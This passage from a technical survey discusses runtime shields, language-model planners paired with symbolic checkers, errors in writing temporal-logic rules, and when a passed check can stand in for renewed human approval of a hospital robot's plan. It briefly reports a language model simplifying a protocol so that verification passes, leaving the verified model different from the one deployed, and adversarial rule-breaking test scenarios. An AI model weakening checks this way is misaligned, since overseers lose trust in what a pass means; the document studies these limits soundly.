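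Rules about rates of change require the shield to remember more of the past. For example, a hospital may want to limit the acceleration of a robot carrying blood samples, which can't be determined from the robot's current position alone. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) builds shields that store exactly k past states for a constraint of order k, and proves that less memory wouldn't suffice. When the state is a position, a limit on acceleration is a constraint of order two, so the shield needs the two previous positions.

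Sensor data may also arrive late. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) handles this by solving a game in which the shield receives each state only after a delay. A robot can also cut across the corner of a forbidden area between two checks and go undetected. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* identifies this as a gap in frameworks that monitor at discrete intervals.

### When the model is wrong

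Suppose the hospital's engineer finds the shield too cautious and adds the assumption that staff keep the disinfection door clear while the robot is in the passage. The passage now belongs to the winning region, so the shield lets the robot in, but somebody leaves a bed in front of the door while the robot is inside.

The shield's behavior after this depends on how the engineer built the game. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the robot wins as soon as the environment does something the model excludes, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. From then on, the shield allows every action, including a move into the kitchen. The planner starts looking for a repair at the same point, because the planned step to the disinfection point has failed. The shield's guarantee can therefore lapse just when someone wants to rely on it for a repaired plan.

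The same construction partly remedies this. Reaching such a state proves that the model is wrong, so the software can raise an alarm and switch to a fallback that the engineer chose in advance. The alarm covers only departures from the model that the shield can observe. If the disinfection point has run out of fluid and its sensor still reports success, the shield treats the robot as clean.

The engineer can also make the model more cautious, so that fewer real events fall outside it. Corsi and colleagues divide the robot's continuous surroundings into cells and assume that the robot may end up in any cell its movement could reach. This keeps the shield safe, but it can forbid harmless actions. With a finer grid, the shield forbids fewer of them but takes longer to compute (19 minutes rather than 3).

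### Getting stuck and falling out of step

The cautious shield for the hospital never lets the robot into the passage, because a bed might appear at any time. The robot can wait in the ward or return to the pharmacy, but it stays contaminated and never makes its kitchen delivery. This breaks no safety rule, so the shield has nothing to correct. Corsi and colleagues report that their simulated robots also sometimes got stuck, which they describe as a known problem with shields.

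The engineer could turn the delivery into a safety constraint by adding a deadline. But if a bed can block the door indefinitely, no strategy meets the deadline, and synthesis fails. The shield can't resolve this, so the hospital has to either rely on an assumption about the door or find another way to deliver. The failed synthesis at least reveals the problem before the robot gets stuck in the ward.

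Even a single override can make the rest of a plan unsuitable. In a test by Bloem and colleagues, a faulty bus arbiter tried to start a data transfer too early, and the shield blocked it. The arbiter still recorded the transfer as under way, so it waited for that transfer to finish before starting another. The arbiter and the shield agreed again only after the time for the blocked transfer had passed. The rule held throughout, but the bus carried no new transfer during that time.

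After a shield changes an action, the robot may not return to its plan by itself. If the shield replaces "enter the passage" with "wait", the robot is still in the ward and can't carry out the plan's next action, "enter the disinfection point". If the plan consists of commands such as "drive five metres, then turn left", the robot can carry out the next command, but in the wrong place. The shield keeps the robot out of the kitchen, but the robot may now break rules that the shield doesn't cover, or fail to make a delivery that a porter is waiting for.

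The control software should therefore treat every override as a failed step, discard the remaining actions, and have the planner repair the plan from the robot's actual state. The repaired plan then needs the same re-check as any other repaired plan against any constraints that the shield doesn't enforce.

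## Language-model planners that repair and re-check their plans

So far, the new steps after an override or a failed step have mostly come from a search program working from a complete formal model. Many recent robots and software agents instead use a large language model, which reads a task in ordinary language and writes a list of actions. The language model can also supply knowledge that nobody put into the formal model, for example that washing a plate means running the dishwasher. But nothing guarantees that the actions are possible in the order given, or that they obey any rule.

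Developers therefore pair the language model with a symbolic checker, an ordinary program that stores each action's preconditions and effects. The two work in a loop:

1. The language model writes a plan, using a fixed vocabulary of actions.
2. The checker steps through the plan and stops at the first action that is impossible or breaks a rule.
3. The language model or another program edits the plan near that action.
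4. The checker tests the edited plan. If it fails, the loop returns to step 3, up to a fixed number of attempts.

An unreliable language model makes the loop slower, but it can't get a bad plan past a sound checker.

This is no longer true if the checker is a learned model. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on correct plans and deliberately damaged copies of them. The network scores how plausible a plan is and marks the risky steps, which a language model then edits. The edits improved plans on average, but the score is a prediction, so a plan with a high score may still break a rule.

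### Where the edit comes from

The simplest way to get edits to a plan is to ask the language model that wrote it. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does this but limits how much the model may rewrite. For a household task, the model first names two to five sub-goals, then writes a block of steps for each. If a step fails during execution, the planner keeps the completed steps and the later blocks, and the model rewrites only the rest of the failed block. The rewrite request includes the reason for the failure, such as trying to pick up an object before finding it.

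Bui and colleagues measured the saving by causing one failure in the middle of each task. SAGE needed an average of 1.18 calls to the language model per recovery, while planners that rewrote the whole remaining plan needed 2.87 to 3.71. The gap was slightly wider on tasks that combined two or three goals. Overall, SAGE needed 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls. Every planner recovered from every failure, so the test was too easy to show whether local edits fail more often than complete rewrites. The saving applies only to recovery, as SAGE's planning as a whole generates about seven times as much text as asking the model once.

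Many errors can be corrected without a language model. If a robot can't grasp a cup because it is standing too far away, the violated precondition implies that the plan needs a move to the cup first. *GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) derives edits from the action model in this way. If an object is inside a closed cupboard, *GAVEL* inserts a move to the cupboard and an action that opens it. It sends a description of the error back to the language model only if the action model implies no correction.

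They tested the approach on 100 simulated household tasks of about 12 actions each, using two small language models. The table gives the success rate and the average number of calls to the language model.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.8%, 1 call | 41.2%, 1 call |
| Every error goes back to the language model | 55.4%, 3.4 calls | 76.4%, 2.7 calls |
| Edits from the action model only | 67.7%, 1 call | 76.2%, 1 call |
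| GAVEL, which combines the two | 88.8%, 1.7 calls | 91.8%, 1.5 calls |

Larger models still needed the checker. Wang and colleagues also wrote 500 instructions, each with two to five tasks, and tested larger models on 100 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 24.6% alone and 99.2% with GAVEL, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 38.6% to 99.4%. The simulation treats each action as a single symbolic step, so these figures don't account for missed grasps or collisions.

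GAVEL makes its edits before the robot starts, while *LOGIV* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repairs plans during execution and gives the language model a smaller role. A classical search program writes both the plan and the repairs, and a vision-language model determines from camera images which facts hold. A separate neural network controls the robot's movements.

LOGIV turns the plan into a dependency graph, with an edge from each action that establishes a condition to the later action that needs it. In one task, a robot builds a toy bridge by placing supports and then laying a beam across them. If its arm knocks a support away while reaching for the beam, the action of placing that support is still marked as completed, but the condition it established no longer holds. The program follows the edge from that action and identifies the beam-laying step as the one that needs the condition.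 It keeps that step in the plan and searches for new steps that restore the condition.

To find out what the new steps must achieve, the program works backwards through the actions it wants to keep:

1. Start with a list that contains the conditions of the goal.
2. Take the last kept action. If it would undo a condition on the list, the repair fails.
3. Otherwise, remove the conditions that the action establishes and add its preconditions.
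4. Repeat with the action before it, until none is left.

The final list contains exactly what must hold when the robot resumes the kept steps.

### What the check covers after an edit

SAGE's repair algorithm simulates the completed actions to work out the current state, tests the new steps from that state, and attaches the later blocks without testing them. If the new steps fail, the language model gets one more attempt, which the algorithm accepts without testing it. The simulated state also does not include anything that other people have changed in the meantime.

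Suppose the first sub-goal is to put milk in the fridge and the second is to put butter there. The original plan leaves the fridge open after the first sub-goal, so the second block has no step that opens it. Then a step fails, and the rewritten steps close the fridge after putting the milk away. The rewritten steps pass the check, but the second block no longer works because the fridge is closed.

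Bui and colleagues also use their checker as a gate that tests each action just before the robot performs it. The gate would stop the robot at the closed fridge, and the plan would then need another repair. In their tests, the gate blocked 206 impossible actions. It raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by about 11 percentage points for a planner with no checks of its own. The gains were smaller for planners that already structured their plans, and could have been due to chance. Such a gate is enough for a closed fridge, but it would stop the hospital robot too late in the service passage, where both remaining moves break a rule.

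After a local repair, LOGIV joins the new steps to the kept ones and passes the whole remaining plan to VAL, a standard plan-validation program, which tests every precondition from the observed state to the goal. If a kept action fails this check, LOGIV replaces it and the steps that depend on it, then tries again. For simple actions, the backward calculation already ensures that the combined plan works, so VAL mainly guards against mistakes in the repair software. When Lu and colleagues turned VAL off, the success rate after a disturbance fell from 60% to 57% in 100 simulated runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

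The check starts from the state the vision-language model reports, so a wrong report can invalidate the result. If the pictures leave a needed fact unclear, the robot may look up to three more times, and then it stops. The robot restored 72% of disturbed conditions with this precaution and 59% without it.

GAVEL re-checks the entire plan after every edit. When an instruction contains several tasks, it also checks their combined plans, because one task can disturb an object that another needs. However, if the plan still fails after the last permitted attempt, the published algorithm has the robot execute it anyway. A passed check can replace a person's approval only if the robot stays where it is in that case.

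These full checks are fast because the plans are short and each has a single predicted trace. On a small on-board computer, SAGE's checker took 0.008 milliseconds per plan, while the language model took several seconds. GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 16.5 seconds to plan an instruction, both with and without GAVEL's checks and edits. The time saved by local repair comes from asking the language model for fewer new steps, so SAGE could also check all the later blocks without noticeable delay.

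Local repair also repeats less work. When Lu and colleagues made LOGIV replan all the remaining actions, the robot redid an average of 1.6 actions whose results were still valid in each repair, compared with 0.2 under local repair.

### Checking agents that work at the same time

A full check takes more computation when several agents act at once, because the result can depend on the order in which they act. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the repair loop to this case. A language model designs a protocol for three to seven software agents that share resources and exchange messages. TLC, an established model checker, then explores every order in which the agents could act and every choice the protocol leaves open.

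If TLC finds a fault, it returns the sequence of steps that leads to it. The most common fault was a deadlock, in which no agent can continue. In a typical case, a coordinating agent finished its work and stopped, but another agent had to repeat a failed step and sent the coordinator one more message. The language model edits the protocol to rule out the reported sequence, and TLC checks the whole protocol again.

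Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks. The first version of the protocol passed in 30 of them, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, but every check finished within a minute, and half took less than a second.

The checks finish this quickly partly because they limit how many messages may wait in each channel, normally to three. When TLC still ran out of time on some difficult tasks, the language model lowered the limit or simplified how agents retry a failed step until the check finished. The agents kept their original retry behaviour in the later simulations, so TLC had verified a simpler protocol than the one they used. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such repairs can depart from the meaning of the task. An approver needs to know if the model was simplified, as well as if a rule was weakened, because both change what the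 passed check establishes.

The agents may also depart from a protocol that passed verification. Each agent is a language model that receives its part of the protocol as written instructions. At run time, a monitor blocks messages and resources that the protocol doesn't include, but it doesn't enforce the order of the steps. In 270 runs on 15 tasks, verified protocols reduced the share of runs that ended in a deadlock or an endless loop from 31.1% to 14.1%.

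### Preconditions, goals and temporal rules

A plan can pass a full check and still violate a temporal safety constraint. SAGE's checker tests only preconditions, and LOGIV's tests preconditions and the goal. If the only precondition for "enter kitchen" is an open door, both would accept a plan that takes a contaminated robot through the open door into the kitchen.

GAVEL adds two rules about the whole plan: the robot must close every container it opens, and it must switch off dangerous appliances after using them. Wang and colleagues call these safety constraints, but by Alpern and Schneider's definition they are liveness requirements, because the robot can always close the fridge later. The checker can test them before execution because it has the complete plan. But the rules don't limit how long the stove stays on, or what the robot does in the meantime.

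TraceFix checks the same temporal safety constraints for every task: the agents never deadlock, no two agents hold the same lock at once, and no locks or unread messages remain when all the agents have finished. It doesn't check rules from the task itself, such as a required order for certain actions.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, cover such rules with Agent-C, a system that controls software agents that act by calling tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Developers write rules about the sequence of calls and the data behind them. Under one rule, the agent can look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

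Whenever the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of earlier calls, and a solver tests whether any continuation of this record could satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that records the error, so the language model can take the error into account at the next step.

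Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complied with the rules before a call that Agent-C allows, it still complies afterward. Here, a record complies if some continuation of it satisfies the rules, which corresponds to any verdict except "false" in three-valued LTL.

A shield's guarantee is stronger than Agent-C's because it holds however the environment behaves, while Agent-C's solver can assume a helpful environment. Under Agent-C's test, the hospital robot could enter the service passage, because the disinfection door is clear in one possible continuation. The test is enough for rules the agent can always keep by omitting a call, such as not looking up an order before identifying the customer. It is riskier for obligations such as closing a file after opening it, because the tool that closes the file may fail. If the language model ends the session with such an obligation unmet,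 Agent-C marks the ending as an error, and the guarantee for completed sessions doesn't apply.

The evaluation used 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test for such agents, and 34 scenarios in which the user tries to get the agent to break a rule. Agent-C reached 100% compliance with every language model. The theorem implies this result if the software is correct and the formal rules express the written policy. The share of tasks completed within the rules, which the theorem doesn't predict, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5.

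### From a safe next action to a finished task

Agent-C replaces one call at a time and doesn't work out how the agent will complete the task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents, including the one on Agent-C. They conclude that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks, and that the guarantees of run-time monitors cover only single steps or short stretches. They rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the top open problems.

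The review also reports that in one study, blocking most of the unsafe actions left few tasks both safe and correctly completed. However, it rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims, each based on only one or two studies, as "very low". That study and Agent-C's both used τ-bench, but Agent-C's agents completed more tasks within the rules than unrestricted agents did. Agent-C's search for a permitted call may explain part of the difference, but the two experiments may not have used the same rules or language models.

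The review's finding that no such system exists should also be read with some caution. Dantas and colleagues searched for studies in May 2026. When they repeated the search in September to test their selection, they found ten older papers that appeared to qualify but had been missed the first time.

SAGE, GAVEL and LOGIV appeared in September and October 2026, too late for the review. The table compares them with the two earlier systems.

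| System | Part edited | Scope of the new check | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | remaining steps of the failed sub-goal | the new steps, then each action before execution | preconditions |
| GAVEL | single actions, before execution | whole plan | preconditions, goal, closing and switching off |
| LOGIV | steps needed to resume the kept plan | whole remaining plan | preconditions, goal |
| TraceFix | protocol code | whole protocol, within limits | deadlock, locks, unread messages |
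| Agent-C | next tool call | record of calls so far | temporal rules on calls and data |

LOGIV comes closest to filling the gap. It generates a replacement segment, validates everything up to the goal, then continues the task. On 20 simulated two-arm tasks with disturbances, its completion rate was 10 to 28 percentage points higher than with the control network alone, and 2 to 5 points higher than with the best of three other repair methods. On real robots, without deliberate disturbances, 17 of 30 trials succeeded with LOGIV, compared with 12 without it. Many of the remaining failures had physical causes that no symbolic check covers, such as a plug that was lined up with its socket but didn't go in.

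LOGIV's rules don't include temporal constraints. An engineer could still express the hospital rule by adding the variable *contaminated* to the action model, as for GR(1) strategies, and making *contaminated* = false a precondition for entering the kitchen. A checker that tests only preconditions would then enforce the rule.

The backward calculation would use the variable as well. If the trolley blocks the corridor and the program keeps the kitchen and dock steps, the new steps must bring the robot to a room next to the kitchen with *contaminated* false, which rules out the direct route through the ward. A liveness requirement, such as returning to the dock again and again forever, can't be written as a precondition.

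The software has to derive the value of *contaminated* from the log of rooms the robot has visited and carry it over into every repair. The vision-language model can't supply this value, because a contaminated robot looks the same as a clean one.

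## Whether the specification says what the approver meant

Somebody has to define the variable *contaminated* before a checker can use it, and the definition may be wrong. In the hospital, the infection-control team explains in ordinary language what it wants, and an engineer translates that into formulas. Every check described so far compares a plan or controller with such formulas. If the formulas miss part of what the team meant, a repaired plan can pass and still do what the team wanted to prevent.

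### How an intention gets lost

Sometimes the engineer writes a formula that doesn't match what the team wants. Suppose the team wants the robot to be in the isolation ward at exactly one step of each errand, and the engineer writes F(ward ∧ X G ¬ward). This formula only requires a step in the ward with no ward visit after it, so a plan with three ward visits satisfies it at the last one. The correct version, ¬ward U (ward ∧ X G ¬ward), also keeps the robot out of the ward before that step. An approved plan that visits the ward once satisfies both formulas, so nobody notices the difference until a repair adds a second visit.

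Other intentions are never written as formulas. Suppose the robot carries vaccines in a box that keeps them cold for 30 minutes. The approved plan takes ten minutes, so nobody thinks to write a rule about temperature. A repair then adds a 40-minute detour, and the vaccines spoil even though the plan passes every check. Correcting the existing formulas wouldn't help, because none of their labels refers to time or temperature. The engineer can add a deadline only after somebody mentions the vaccines.

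A rule may also be impossible to write in LTL because it compares different possible runs. Suppose the hospital doesn't want anyone watching the robot to know when it is carrying controlled drugs. The robot can use the corridor for every load, or the staff lift for every load. But if it uses the lift for controlled drugs and the corridor for everything else, its route reveals the load.

An LTL formula accepts or rejects each trace separately. A formula that permits sending every load by corridor must accept the trace in which ordinary goods travel by corridor, and one that permits sending every load by lift must accept the trace in which controlled drugs travel by lift. Sending ordinary goods by corridor and controlled drugs by lift reveals the load, but it produces only these two traces, so any formula that permits both harmless arrangements also permits this one.

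The requirement that the route must not reveal the load is a hyperproperty, a requirement on a whole set of traces. A checker can test it by running two copies of the controller with different loads and comparing the routes. The engineer can also write "always use the corridor", which LTL can express but which is stricter than necessary. Without either measure, a repair that changes the route for only one kind of load can pass every formula and still reveal the load.

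### Writing and reading formulas

People often make mistakes with temporal logic, even on short formulas. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them heard a roboticist explain LTL incorrectly at a research talk and no one in the audience noticed. They first collected likely errors from 90 students, then tested 57 other students, 29 researchers who had used or seen LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

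Participants wrote formulas for English sentences, described formulas in English, and decided whether traces satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with three coloured lights. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) reports five further surveys. The table gives the share of wrong answers, with the first study in the top three rows.

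| Participants | Writing formulas | Describing formulas | Judging traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 47% | 23% | – |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% | – |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% | – |
| 22 students of automated planning, 2023 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| 18 students of automated planning, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| 24 respondents from a research symposium on temporal logic | 34% | 20% | 8% |
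| 31 engineering students, before a lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| 24 engineering students, after the lecture | 63% | 39% | 20% |

The questions differed between groups, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made the most mistakes when writing formulas, which is the engineer's task in the hospital. The symposium respondents got a third of their formulas wrong, although some answered in a 15-minute slot.

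Some of the common errors would change what the hospital's rules require. The most frequent error in the first study's writing task was leaving out an "always". Without its "always" operator, G, the kitchen rule would apply only to the first step, when the robot is still in the store. About half of the 57 students also confused "until" with "weak until". In the kitchen rule, that mistake would make disinfection compulsory after every ward visit.

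Fourteen people in the later surveys, including researchers from the symposium, made the same mistake as the engineer in the ward example when they tried to write that a red light is on exactly once.

The later surveys also found errors about what happens at the end of a trace. Under the convention used here, the last state repeats forever, so a plan that ends in the ward satisfies the kitchen rule. If the trace simply stops, the rule's "next" operator requires a step that doesn't exist, so the same plan fails. An engineer who copies a formula unchanged from a tool with the other convention may therefore change its meaning.

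Participants worked on abstract questions without a verification tool, so an engineer with a real model would probably catch some of these mistakes. But Greenman and colleagues warn that a tool won't reveal an error if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way. The surveys are better evidence about engineers than about approvers, who rarely write formulas and instead have to decide whether the written rules are enough.

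### Judging whether the rules are enough

Validation, unlike verification, tests whether meeting the specification gives people what they want. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined how well people do this. The title refers to signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical values and time windows.

The study's 62 participants looked at maps of a capture-the-flag game in which a blue team had to fetch a flag and avoid stationary red opponents. Each map came with a set of rules for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could follow the rules. Each person judged 30 cases.

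Participants judged 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so always answering "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended towards that answer, so they were usually right about rule sets that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. That mistake is dangerous for an approver, because it means accepting rules that permit a harmful plan.

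Participants preferred the rules translated into English, but the translation didn't make them significantly more accurate than the formulas did. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. An approver therefore can't rely on an expert's confidence to show that the rules are correct.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace judgements from *Little Tricky Logic* and found a similar bias. Participants in that study did better overall, but they found it harder to recognise that a trace violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

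A natural remedy is to make people work through examples before they answer. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same short title, tested this with 55 participants and a similar game. Each person judged ten rule sets, this time with only two possible answers, sufficient or insufficient. Two groups had to draw example plans first. They needed three plans that followed the rules and won to call the rules sufficient, or one that followed the rules and lost to call them insufficient. In one of these groups, software rejected any plan that broke the rules.

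| Group | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No example plans | 62% | 20 min |
| Example plans without feedback | 66% | 36 min |
| Example plans with feedback | 67% | 40 min |

Neither accuracy nor average confidence differed significantly between the groups. The groups that drew plans spent almost twice as long on the task for little or no benefit. These figures exclude eight people who gave up, so they describe only participants who made an effort.

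The plans participants drew show why the exercise helped so little. When a rule set was insufficient, participants who wrongly accepted it were especially likely to have drawn plans that followed the rules correctly. They understood the rules well enough to find winning plans, but they missed the losing one that the rules also allowed. Finding three winning plans doesn't show that a rule set is sufficient, because allowing even one losing plan makes it insufficient. One participant had a better method, imagining a robot that wanted to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it.

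Neither experiment measures how well a hospital manager would do. Most participants were new to temporal logic and to the game, and a mistake cost them only a small part of their payment. A manager knows the hospital and has more to lose from a mistake. But the participants had a precise definition of success and shorter rules than those of most real robots. Siu and colleagues decline to predict performance in practice from their results, but they show that there is little support for the usual claim that people can easily understand formal rules. They reviewed 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested its rules on anyone but its authors.

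### Rules translated by machine

A language model can write the formulas instead of the engineer, but the result may be syntactically valid and still have the wrong meaning. For the kitchen rule, the model might write G(ward → F disinfected). Any LTL tool accepts this, but the formula allows the robot to go from the ward to the kitchen and disinfect itself afterwards.

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe. They say that translators from ordinary language into PDDL mostly produce valid syntax but often get the meaning wrong, and they report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark had the correct meaning.

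This range comes from a single benchmark, and the review covers work from 2022 onwards, so newer language models may do better. One wrong fact can make the PDDL translation of a whole planning problem fail, so the benchmark doesn't show that a language model would get two out of three individual LTL rules wrong.

A benchmark includes correct answers, so researchers can use it to measure whether translations have the right meaning. The hospital has no such answer, so someone has to read the language model's formula and judge whether it is right. Participants in the game experiments did badly at this kind of task. A program can help by comparing two independent translations. It can determine whether the two LTL formulas are equivalent and, if they aren't, find a trace that satisfies one but violates the other. The infection-control team can then decide whether that trace is acceptable. If both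 translations contain the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it.

### Example plans for the approver

The same technique works for a formula written by a person. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching program that changes a correct formula in ways that match known misunderstandings. If a learner chooses an altered formula, the program shows a trace on which it differs from the correct one. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. A missing or imagined "always" was again the most common problem. These counts don't measure how much the feedback helps.

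An engineer could use the method to ask the infection-control team what they meant. The table lists four formulas that somebody might confuse with the kitchen rule, G(ward → X(¬kitchen W disinfected)). For each, it gives a plan that satisfies either that formula or the kitchen rule, but not both.

| Altered rule | Plan to show the team | Kitchen rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| without "always" | store, …, ward, kitchen, dock | rejects | accepts |
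| "until" instead of "weak until" | store, …, ward, then dock for good | accepts | rejects |
| without "next" | store, …, ward with disinfection at the same step, kitchen, dock | rejects | accepts |
| G(ward → F disinfected) | store, …, ward, kitchen, disinfection point, dock | rejects | accepts |

The team only has to say whether the robot may carry out each plan, which requires no knowledge of temporal logic. If its four answers match the kitchen rule, the engineer can exclude all four misreadings. If the team would allow the third plan because it considers disinfection inside the ward good enough, the engineer has to change the rule.

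The evidence for this remedy is indirect. People who knew LTL made far fewer mistakes when judging traces than when writing formulas. But they were comparing traces with a formula, whereas the team would compare plans with what it wants. In the experiment with example plans, participants had to find the plans themselves and often missed the bad ones, so it makes sense for a program to search for them. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people automatically generated edge cases, but they didn't test the idea.

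Example plans can also reveal rules that nobody has written down. A pharmacist who sees a plan with arrival times may notice that a 40-minute trip would spoil the vaccines. A program that selects plans by their labels will show such a trip only by chance, so the engineer should include some unusually long or roundabout plans. For the rule about controlled drugs, the program has to show two plans side by side, because neither looks wrong alone.

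### Questions from the robot and ready-made patterns

A robot can also ask about gaps in its instructions. In *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, Rosser, Arkin and colleagues (2023) present a system that turns typed instructions into GR(1) specifications. They demonstrated it with a simulated robot that moves between the modules of the International Space Station. If synthesis fails, the system proceeds as follows:

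1. It adds one possible connection between two modules to a copy of its world model.
2. It tries synthesis again. If that fails, it discards the connection and tries another.
3. If synthesis succeeds, it asks the person whether the connection really exists.
4. If the answer is yes, it updates its model and carries out the instruction. Otherwise it continues the search.

The person answers a question about the world in ordinary language and doesn't need to see a formula. The system also adds no assumption without asking, unlike a repair tool that changes the specification by itself. But it asks only when synthesis fails. If it misreads an instruction and some controller can carry out the misread version, it doesn't ask, and most of the mistakes discussed here are like this. For example, G(ward → F disinfected) is easy to satisfy, so the robot would start work without any question being asked.

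Reusable patterns help engineers avoid mistakes when writing formulas. A pattern is a tested formula with blanks, such as "after A, no B until C", and the engineer fills in *ward*, *kitchen* and *disinfected*. Greenman and colleagues mention one collection for robot missions that draws on hundreds of requirements written in ordinary language. With a suitable pattern, the engineer can't forget the "always" or misplace the "next". But the engineer can still choose the wrong pattern, and few people would notice whether its "until C" guarantees that C happens.

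Patterns also make it easier to turn formulas back into English for an approver. The teaching program translates G(α → F β) as "whenever α holds, eventually β will hold". When a formula fits no pattern, the program translates it piece by piece, which can produce sentences like "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Even good English is a limited safeguard, since participants in the capture-the-flag study were no more accurate with the English version of the rules.

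### Rules that have never been tested

A formula can also pass many checks without affecting the result. Suppose the engineer has written the team's rule as "after the ward, disinfect", or G(ward → F disinfected). The approved plan never enters the ward, so it satisfies the formula vacuously, whatever comes after the arrow. The hospital could check a thousand such plans without learning whether the disinfection part is right.

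A simple test detects vacuous passes. The checker replaces "F disinfected" with "false", which no plan can satisfy, and checks the plan again. The altered formula, G(ward → false), means the robot never enters the ward. If the plan still passes, the disinfection part had no effect on the first result. The table shows both checks for the approved plan and three possible repairs after the trolley blocks the corridor.

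| Plan after the pharmacy | Rule | Altered rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor, kitchen, dock | pass | pass | vacuous pass |
| ward, disinfection point, kitchen, dock | pass | fail | genuine pass |
| ward, kitchen, dock | fail | fail | violation |
| ward, kitchen, disinfection point, dock | pass | fail | genuine pass, but contaminated in the kitchen |

The rule is therefore not really tested until a repaired plan sends the robot into the ward. The last row shows that the rule is wrong, because it accepts a plan that takes a contaminated robot into the kitchen. The vacuity test doesn't detect this error, because the disinfection part of the rule affected the result. As Greenman and colleagues point out, a formula can pass such tests and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. One of the example plans for the infection-control team would have exposed the mistake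 before the robot set off.

Vacuity testing is better at finding a missing "always". If the engineer writes only ward → F disinfected, the formula applies only to the first step, when the robot is in the store. Every plan from the store then passes, including the one that goes from the ward straight to the kitchen and the dock. The altered formula passes too, so the checker reports a vacuous pass even though the plan visits the ward. The engineer can tell from this contradiction that something is wrong with the formula.

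The engineer can find this out without waiting for a repair. Before the original plan goes to the approver, a program can search the model for any plan that fails the altered formula. If the formula includes the "always", the program finds a plan through the ward, which the engineer can show to the infection-control team, but if the "always" is missing it finds none, because every plan starts in the store.

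During execution, the checker can record which rules have had a genuine pass. When it accepts a repair, it can list the rules that the repaired plan is the first to test.

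## Replacing a new approval with a passed check

Suppose the hospital robot's detour has passed every check, but the logistics manager who approved the original route is in a meeting. Somebody has to decide whether the robot may continue without asking her. The argument that it may has five premises:

1. Everything the manager relied on is in the specification, or no permitted repair can change it.
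2. The specification means what she meant.
3. The model still matches the world.
4. The checker is sound, and the software that plans and executes the repair can't influence it.
5. Repairs that pass one at a time don't add up to a plan that nobody would have accepted.

If all five premises are true, the repaired plan keeps everything that mattered to the manager, so a new approval would only cause a delay. If one is false, the robot may carry out a plan that passed the check but she would have refused. A passed check doesn't show that the premises are true, so the hospital needs other evidence for them.

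### What the approver relied on

If the manager relied on the pharmacist's hours or on a route that avoids the visitors' lift, she could add those facts to the specification. But people often notice that they relied on something only after it has changed, so even a careful interview is unlikely to produce a complete list.

The list doesn't have to be complete if the hospital limits the repairs instead. For example, it could allow only detours through corridors that the robot already uses, and only if the robot reaches every stop within five minutes of the approved time. Such a detour can't include the visitors' lift, and the robot will still meet the pharmacist unless the shift ends within those five minutes.

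These limits also exclude useful repairs. The detour through the ward and the disinfection point satisfies the hospital rule, but it takes the robot into a room full of patients, whom the manager had no reason to think about when she approved a route through the corridor. The premise is therefore plausible for small detours in familiar places, but much weaker for repairs that add a new kind of action, such as the Baxter robot's arm movement across the front of the table.

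### Whether the rules are right

A new approval can catch a faulty rule that the formal check can't. A manager who reads "ward, kitchen, disinfection point" may see at once that the kitchen shouldn't come before disinfection.

But people also overlook such mistakes, as the participants in Siu and colleagues' study did. If the engineer showed the manager example plans before the first errand, this premise supports a new approval mainly when a repair is the first to test a rule.

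### A failed step as evidence against the model

The premise that the model matches the world is the hardest to defend, since plans often need repair because the model was wrong. The approved plan also passed its check, but it failed because there was a trolley in a corridor that the model showed as free. The new check uses the same model with one correction.

One error can also make others more likely. Suppose that in 20 of every 1,000 errands the model is wrong about the places a detour would use, and that a planned step fails in 30% of those errands but only 5% of the rest. A step then fails in 6 of the 20 errands and 49 of the other 980. Of the 55 errands that need a repair, 6 have an error on the detour, or 11%, compared with 2% of all errands. These numbers are invented, but the effect is realistic when errors have a common cause. For example, building work that closes one corridor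 often closes the next one too.

Detours also tend to lead through places where the model is less tested. The robot confirms the map of its usual corridor every day, but perhaps nobody has checked the map of the service passage since last year. The planner also looks for the shortest route in the model, so it is more likely to choose a route if an error makes that route look shorter than it is.

How much a failure counts against the model depends on what happened.

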